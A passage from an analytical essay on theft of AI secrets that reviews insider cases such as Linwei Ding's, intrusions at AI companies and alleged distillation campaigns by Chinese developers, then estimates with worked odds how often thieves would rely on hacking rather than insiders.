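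His lawyers told the jury that he had kept the notes for his own use. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files. On 29 January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

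That part of the verdict lasted less than seven months. Section 1831 requires the thief to have a foreign state's benefit in mind when taking the secret. Prosecutors based the charges on the uploads from May 2022 to April 2023, but most of their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state-controlled bodies dated from that autumn. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Judge Vince Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Ding was already looking for state partners when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but the judge did not think prosecutors had presented that download to the jury as a theft.

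Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 and upheld the other seven, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Prosecutors never proved that Ding was working for China, according to The Next Web. Chhabria had said in an earlier ruling that they did not have to, Courthouse News reports, and the same was true in Xiaoqing Zheng's case. Prosecutors instead lacked proof of Ding's intent at the time of the uploads. A list of section 1831 convictions would therefore have included Ding in January but not after the August ruling. That ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

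On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined, but reports differ on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

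In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft of trade secrets or benefited from it. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing.

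The evidence fits an engineer who wanted to found a company better than it fits an intelligence operation. It is also unclear whether the theft succeeded by Kao and Tadepalli's standard, because the main beneficiary was the thief's own start-up.

### Other insiders

Apple's self-driving car project lost secrets to at least one insider. Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer, returned from paternity leave in 2018 and told Apple he was leaving to work for the Chinese carmaker XPeng. Apple found that he had downloaded files and taken circuit boards and a server from its laboratories. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport. He pleaded guilty to stealing a circuit-board design and received 120 days in prison, after prosecutors asked for a lower sentence because of his cooperation. Prosecutors charged two more engineers from the project, Jizhong Chen in 2019 and Weibao Wang in 2023. Wang had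 flown to China in 2018, on the day agents searched his home.

A similar dispute at Tesla never reached a criminal court. In 2019 Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, who had copied source code for its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to a personal account before joining XPeng. Cao admitted the copying but denied passing anything on, and the two sides settled in 2021. These cases involved AI, which self-driving cars use to interpret camera images, but the companies were protecting driving technology rather than a general-purpose model.

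Suppliers of AI hardware have also lost secrets. Peter Kim, the Broadcom engineer who appears twice in the CSIS survey, took files about networking chips for data centres shortly before joining a Chinese start-up. In 2024 a South Korean court convicted a former employee of SK Hynix, which makes memory for Nvidia's AI chips. She had printed thousands of pages about reducing manufacturing defects before moving to Huawei. Both sets of files would have been useful for many kinds of chips, so these are AI cases only in a broad sense.

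Smuggling is a separate problem from the theft of trade secrets. A smuggler may well hold a trusted position, but the buyer gets finished hardware rather than the knowledge needed to make it. The Next Web mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China.

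US AI companies have also accused each other of theft, in disputes with no known Chinese beneficiary. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to get its secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied this. These cases suggest that engineers may be as tempted to take secrets to a domestic competitor as to one in China.

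Insiders have leaked model weights too, though not for China as far as anyone knows. In January 2024 a model appeared online under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. A year earlier, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leakers did not have to take them from the developer's network.

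### Intrusions

The best-known intrusion at an AI developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. According to the New York Times, which revealed it in July 2024, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed its newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

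OpenAI has not published its evidence for that belief, so outsiders can't assess it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. The memo did not identify this hacker as Chinese. The breach also shows that a theft at an AI company can stay out of public lists for more than a year. OpenAI knew of it for at least 15 months before the public did, and the public learned of it only because people talked to a newspaper.

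A suspected Chinese group tried to hack OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI, which calls the group SweetSpecter, reported in October that the hackers had sent phishing emails to employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. An attachment carried malware that would have let them control the computer. OpenAI said its defences had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. In May, the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign that used the same malware against fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have ties to one American AI organisation. Neither company linked the hackers to a particular Chinese service, and nobody has reported that they stole anything.

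Other intrusions have no known link to China. In 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, said it had taken about a terabyte of data, and published some of it. In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts models for many developers, disclosed that someone it did not identify might have obtained passwords and access keys that users had stored on one of its services. The AI-run hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 is a different kind of case, because the hackers used the company's model to attack other organisations.

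American officials treat AI developers as targets for foreign spies. A White House memorandum of October 2024 made competitors' operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority, but it does not describe a break-in by the MSS or the PLA. Officials have been much more specific about Chinese companies that use American models from outside the companies that developed them.

### Distillation

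To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, but its developer never sees the original's weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distils their models in violation of their terms of use.

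OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

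Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers, which made the developers' requests harder to spot. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Thousands of such explanations can help train another model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and such grades can be used to train another model.

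Some of Anthropic's evidence for who was behind the accounts sounds strong. Details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which an ordinary customer would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for chip export controls, and outsiders cannot examine its account records.

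The alleged scale has since grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and linked 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than nine times the total Anthropic had given for three companies in February. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later in September.

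The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered the campaigns. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, a claim that is hard to test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

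The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained, just as terabytes are a poor measure of a hack. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny part of the text that a large model learns from, but carefully chosen examples can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 such examples to pass much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers of a paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its training data came from the web and could have included text those models had written. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale,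 2026) reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Distillation is common, as the companies' defenders fairly point out. Fortune (2026) describes the boundary between theft and standard industry practice as disputed, and both Anthropic and the American agencies accept that the technique itself is legitimate. They object to false accounts, evaded restrictions and the use of a competitor's product to build a rival one.

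Distillation is neither insider theft nor hacking, because no employee of the American company helps and the developer does not enter the company's internal network. The developer sends requests through a service that the company sells to the public, and receives the same kind of answers as other customers. Lying to open an account breaks the company's terms, but it is closer to buying goods through a front company than to breaking into a warehouse. It is also doubtful that the answers are trade secrets, since the company sells them, although there may be a stronger case for the hidden reasoning behind them.

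Some of the reported methods come closer to hacking. ClawBeat's summary mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys to other customers' accounts. A developer that uses such a key is accessing an account without authorization, even if it never accesses the model's weights. The same summary describes developers buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Such a buyer may never contact Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic would find the purchase very hard to detect.

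### The cases compared

| Target | Method | Asset | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding) | Insider | Designs and software for AI data centres | Chinese start-ups, including his own |
| Apple (three engineers) | Insider; one admitted, two charged | Self-driving car technology | Chinese companies |
| Tesla (Cao) | Insider, alleged in a civil suit | Autopilot source code | XPeng, alleged |
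| Broadcom (Kim) | Insider | Networking chips | Chinese start-up |
| SK Hynix | Insider | Chip manufacturing methods | Huawei |
| xAI (Li) | Insider, alleged in a civil suit | Secrets about Grok | OpenAI, alleged; no Chinese link |
| Mistral | Insider at a customer | Weights of an older model | None known; posted publicly |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Intrusion | Staff discussions | None known |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Attempted intrusion | Unknown | Unknown; suspected Chinese hackers |
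| Nvidia, 2022 | Intrusion | Company data | Extortion group; no known Chinese link |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Intrusion | Users' passwords and keys | Unknown |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Neither (distillation) | Model outputs | Chinese AI developers, alleged |

Seven people in the table took secrets, or allegedly did, and in each case the likely beneficiary was a Chinese company. Only Ding took them from a company that builds the most advanced general-purpose models. The one hacking attempt with a suspected Chinese origin apparently failed. No company or government has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

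## How far the historical mix applies to AI labs

Past thefts for China's benefit could serve as a reference class for a future theft from an AI lab, meaning a group of cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. But their mix of insiders and hacking will predict the method only if the new theft resembles the old ones in the things that determine how thieves work. Similarly, an insurer can use the claim rate among young drivers to price a policy for a new young driver, but that rate becomes a poor guide once the insurer learns that the driver races cars.

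### Choosing a reference class

The best argument for applying the historical mix of insiders and hacking to AI labs is that much has stayed the same. The MSS still runs both recruiters and hackers, and Chinese companies still want technology that American competitors won't sell them. AI labs also resemble earlier victims. In more than half of the cases that Kao and Tadepalli studied, the target was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrowly defined industry. Of the industries that thieves targeted, 88% made goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of industries in general. A leading AI lab fits both descriptions, since armies want its technology. Linwei Ding's theft from Google also followed a familiar pattern. Anyone who discards the historical mix has to use their own judgement instead, which may rest on little more than a plausible story.

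The best argument against applying the historical mix to AI labs is that the method depends on who the thief is and what they want, and both may be different this time. The mix seems to vary between industries, with employees more prominent in thefts from materials companies and hackers in thefts from information technology companies, so an average over both could be wrong for each. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so the record has no direct evidence of how thieves would go about one.

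A narrower class, limited to thefts from developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, would be more similar to AI labs but would contain only Ding's case. A single insider case would be unsurprising whether insiders accounted for half of thefts or only 30%, so it can't show which is closer to the truth. It therefore makes more sense to start from the broad class and adjust for the known differences.

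### Weights and know-how

A thief needs very little explanation to use stolen model weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued in a report on protecting weights that a thief who has them needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The Chinese buyer of DuPont's pigment process wanted former DuPont staff as well as blueprints, but a buyer of weights could manage without the people who trained the model. This removes one of the main advantages of insiders and shifts the mix towards hacking.

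The size of the file, by contrast, could make insiders more important. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about rapid AI progress, assumes that a thief would have to move about two terabytes. Unit 61398 took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months, and at that rate two terabytes would take about three months. But AI labs can keep weights on a few central servers and restrict how much data leaves them. A hacker who meets such limits has a reason to recruit someone who can lift them or carry a drive out of the building. Strong protection for weights could therefore lead to more insider thefts, especially ones that combine an insider with hacking, which have been rare so far.

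Know-how is harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences. Dean compares stealing one kilobyte of such secrets with stealing two terabytes of weights and calls the difference roughly a millionfold, but it is two billionfold. An employee can memorise a kilobyte, and software that monitors downloads cannot detect that.

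This pushes the mix towards insiders, but less than it might seem, because the same knowledge is on many laptops and messaging systems that hackers can reach without reaching the servers that hold the weights. The hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 did this. Some leaks would involve neither an insider nor a hacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly technical conversation, perhaps at a conference, so that a researcher gives away more than they realise. The paid talks that Yanjun Xu arranged for visiting aviation engineers offered similar opportunities.

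Know-how can be worth more than weights, because a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But know-how goes out of date. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, two-year-old methods need about eight times as much computing power as the newest ones. A thief who wants to keep up needs repeated access, which could come from a hacker who stays in the network or an employee who stays in the job, but not from an engineer who leaves with a folder of documents.

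### Can the recipient use what was stolen?

A method that obtains many files may still yield little technology. Jon Lindsay, a researcher on cyber conflict, argued in the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015) that China struggled to turn even legitimately acquired foreign data into a competitive advantage, "let alone make sense of petabytes of stolen data". He blamed information overload and a bureaucracy whose parts don't share what they have, and he thought the problem was worst for the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft. Brenner's *Response to Jon Lindsay* (2015) objected that Lindsay's longer article on the subject focused almost exclusively on operations between armed forces. If so, that article is a weaker guide to commercial theft.

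If Lindsay was right, the historical mix of thefts overstates what hackers contributed and understates the value of people who could explain the files. Trade figures in Kao and Tadepalli's December 2025 draft offer some support, since Chinese exports in the targeted sectors fell at first and later recovered, with no net gain. But many of the thieves wanted to start small businesses, which can do well without affecting a country's exports.

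The best evidence on absorption comes from the Cold War. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied. The database records what the Stasi received rather than what Western police discovered, so it avoids the selection effect that distorts lists of Chinese espionage cases. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying.

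*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson, draws on a database of 189,725 items of information from 2,968 informants. The economists used keywords to assign most of the items to 16 industries. They then tested whether the productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in an industry after informants had sent more information about it. They allowed for the initial size of the gap and for both countries' own research, measured by patents. To check that the spying caused the change, they looked at industries that lost a source when an informant suddenly stopped reporting, and found a similar or somewhat larger effect. The information did not narrow the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which didn't receive it.

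A small number of high-quality items produced most of the gains. The typical informant supplied four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. The gains were larger in industries already close to the West German level. East German industries that received more stolen information did less research of their own, which seems to have been a downside of the spying.

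Lindsay's doubts seem to apply less to AI than to fighter aircraft, because Chinese AI developers are close behind the American leaders and the doubts depend on how far behind the recipient is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests, although DeepSeek had reportedly trained them with about a tenth of the computing power. Engineers who can do that could probably understand a stolen training method without its inventor's help. An insider's ability to explain the know-how may therefore matter less for AI than it did for DuPont's pigment.

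The Stasi's files cover informants but not hackers, so they can't show which route works better. But the gains were concentrated in a few items, which is further evidence that the number of thefts is a poor measure of their value.

### Who would want the secrets

Many of the insiders in American court records wanted a job or a business of their own. Know-how is useful for both, since an engineer who understands how a leading lab trains its models can earn a high salary in Beijing even without stealing any files. There is no obvious reason why people with these motives should be rarer at AI labs than they were at Coca-Cola or GE.

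Model weights are less useful to an engineer moving to a new employer, because serving customers with them takes a great many chips and the original developer might recognise the model. A state intelligence service could run the model in secret, for example to find flaws in foreign software, without ever selling it. Such a service is therefore the most likely thief of weights, at least for a model that its developer has not released. Individuals have sometimes taken weights, including those of Meta's and Mistral's models, but they posted the files publicly.

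A state service is more likely than a job-seeker to use hackers, because it already employs them and one more attack adds little cost. According to RAND, the most capable services could put the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and $1 billion into a single operation. AI may lower the cost of an attack further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the most advanced AI agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown flaws.

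But a service with that much money and patience can also recruit people. RAND lists bribery, threats against relatives, and training a candidate for years before they apply for a job. So hacking makes up a larger share of the mix when the thief is a state than it does in a record full of job-seekers, but probably not as large a share as the record of Chinese hacking alone would suggest.

### The people inside the labs

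AI researchers change employers often, and each move gives them a chance to take secrets along. This raises insiders' share of know-how theft. It has less effect on the theft of model weights, because labs can let people do research on a model without letting them copy its weights.

People also often mention where members of the workforce come from. At a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Ro Khanna said that 38% of the top AI researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin. He offered the figure as evidence of what the country gains from immigration, and gave no source. "Origin" covers Chinese citizens, naturalised Americans, and people whose families left China generations ago. Khanna's example was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an American citizen born in Taiwan.

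Citizenship and family ties can affect how much pressure the Chinese state can apply. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that the state exploits relatives in China, business interests and worries about immigration status. None of these follows from ethnicity. An American of Chinese descent may have no relatives in China, and a European executive may have a factory there. Xu's contact at Safran's Suzhou office and the Canadian-German businessman Klaus Pflugbeil had little in common except ties to China that someone could exploit.

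None of this is strong evidence about any individual. If origin made no difference to anyone's honesty, about 38% of the thieves at American labs would still be of Chinese origin, because 38% of the researchers are. Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets, and that 0.5% of them, or five people, were passing secrets to China. Even if all five were among the 380 of Chinese origin, a lab that treated all 380 as suspects would be wrong about 375 of them, or nearly 99%. This supports John Yang's advice to the committee to base policy on evidence of conduct, not ancestry.

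It is also unclear whether the historical mix should be adjusted for the origins of AI researchers. Semiconductor companies and aerospace laboratories also employed many foreign-born engineers, and the record already reflects whatever effect this had. The mix would need adjusting only if AI labs differed from earlier victims in this respect, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### Cheaper substitutes

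A company has no reason to steal what it can get more easily another way, and the simplest other way to get know-how is hiring. A Chinese developer can lawfully hire a researcher for their general skill and experience, as long as the researcher doesn't pass on trade secrets. The line between experience and secrets is hard to draw, so some insider theft will look like ordinary recruitment and never appear in a list of cases.

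Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and distillation are both substitutes for stealing weights. American companies and agencies have accused several Chinese developers of distillation. David Shedd, the former intelligence official, told the House committee that distillation lets Chinese companies skip the investment American companies have made. Neither substitute gives access to a model that its developer keeps for internal use, and a distilled copy may lack some of the original's abilities.

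These substitutes should reduce the number of thefts, and they probably change the mix as well. A private company that just wants a good model can download or distil one. The remaining thefts would mostly target unreleased models and unpublished methods, which labs guard most closely and which interest states as much as companies. That favours hacking or a combined operation for stealing weights. Hiring replaces some thefts of know-how in which an engineer would otherwise have taken files to a new job, so insiders could account for a smaller share of the remaining thefts even if labs did nothing to stop them.

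The availability of free and nearly equivalent models may be the biggest difference between AI and the industries in the older cases. Those cases had substitutes for theft too, such as the licence that China could have bought from DuPont, but a company that wanted to make white pigment could not download the process.

### What researchers expect

Researchers who have studied theft from AI labs worry about both insiders and hacking, but have mostly avoided estimating each one's share of thefts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, reported a discussion in which experts compared security at many frontier labs to that of universities or start-ups. The experts thought this left the labs open to intrusion, insiders, and thefts that nobody would notice.

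RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report on AI model weights, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. The experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed widely about how feasible particular kinds of human espionage were, and much less about ordinary hacking. RAND chose the 38 methods on its list of ways to steal weights mainly because someone had used them successfully before. Its examples of human espionage include Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI for Moscow, the British double agent Kim Philby, and Hanjuan Jin, the Motorola engineer who also appears in the CSIS survey. These cases show that a method can work, but not how often thieves choose it.

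RAND also warns against relying on known cases. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. If hacking stays secret more often than insider theft does, the historical mix understates hacking by the states most likely to want model weights. But the experts may know more about secret hacking than about undiscovered spies.

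The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently put human intelligence first among ways to steal know-how. That category includes employees who let something slip in conversation, who are not insiders in the sense used for the historical cases. The experts also answered yes or no on whether an attacker could carry out each method, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most experts thought a method feasible, not that thieves would use it more often than others. For both reasons, the ranking is not a forecast that insiders will dominate. The experts' views also varied with their professional backgrounds. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered advanced physical security essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the cost.

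Dean is more specific, and relies on a single historical case. He assumes that 0.5% of staff were passing on secrets, based on the number of Soviet spies among the 1,000 or so most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He assumes the rate rises to 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 people would have access, which would mean 20 spies or coerced employees at one company. The Manhattan Project resembles an AI lab in the importance of its secrets. But some of its best-known spies helped the Soviet Union out of political conviction, while it was an American ally in the war. The motives in Chinese cases have more often been money and careers.

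Dean reports a strong consensus in polls from AI security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The polls did not cover how the theft would happen. Averaging security experts' opinions with the historical mix would also count the historical cases twice, because the experts learned much of what they know from those cases.

### A worked example

The adjustments can be combined using odds, meaning the number of hacks for every theft by another route. In the recount of the CSIS survey, hacking accounted for 28% of the clear thefts, or 48% when every doubtful intrusion is included and every doubtful human case is left out. Those shares correspond to odds of 0.39 and 0.92. Each difference between AI labs and earlier victims multiplies the odds by some factor, which is above one if the difference makes hacking more likely relative to theft by people.

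The factors below are illustrative because no data exist from which to estimate them. For model weights, the example assumes that the odds of choosing hacking over another route are three times as high for a state service as for the average past thief, and that guarded servers then halve those odds because an outsider needs help. For know-how, it assumes that the ease of carrying ideas in one's head cuts the odds of hacking to a third, and that the many copies on laptops and messaging systems then double them.

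| Illustrative adjustment | Hacking's share, starting from 28% | Hacking's share, starting from 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: state service as thief (× 3) | 54% | 73% |
| Weights: guarded servers as well (× ½) | 37% | 58% |
| Know-how: ideas in people's heads (× ⅓) | 11% | 24% |
| Know-how: many copies as well (× 2) | 21% | 38% |

With both adjustments, hacking accounts for 37% to 58% of thefts of weights and 21% to 38% of thefts of know-how. The difference between the two assets is about as large as the difference between the two starting points, so a single figure for "theft from AI labs" would obscure how much hacking's share depends on what is stolen.

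Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the factors as exact. If each factor could be half or twice its stated value, hacking's share would run from 13% to 85% for weights and from 6% to 71% for know-how. Correcting for how often each kind of theft becomes known would add another uncertain factor and widen the ranges further. The calculation also has no separate category for cases that involve both hacking and an insider. This is a serious gap for weights, because an outside hacker would most need an insider's help when the target is a guarded server.
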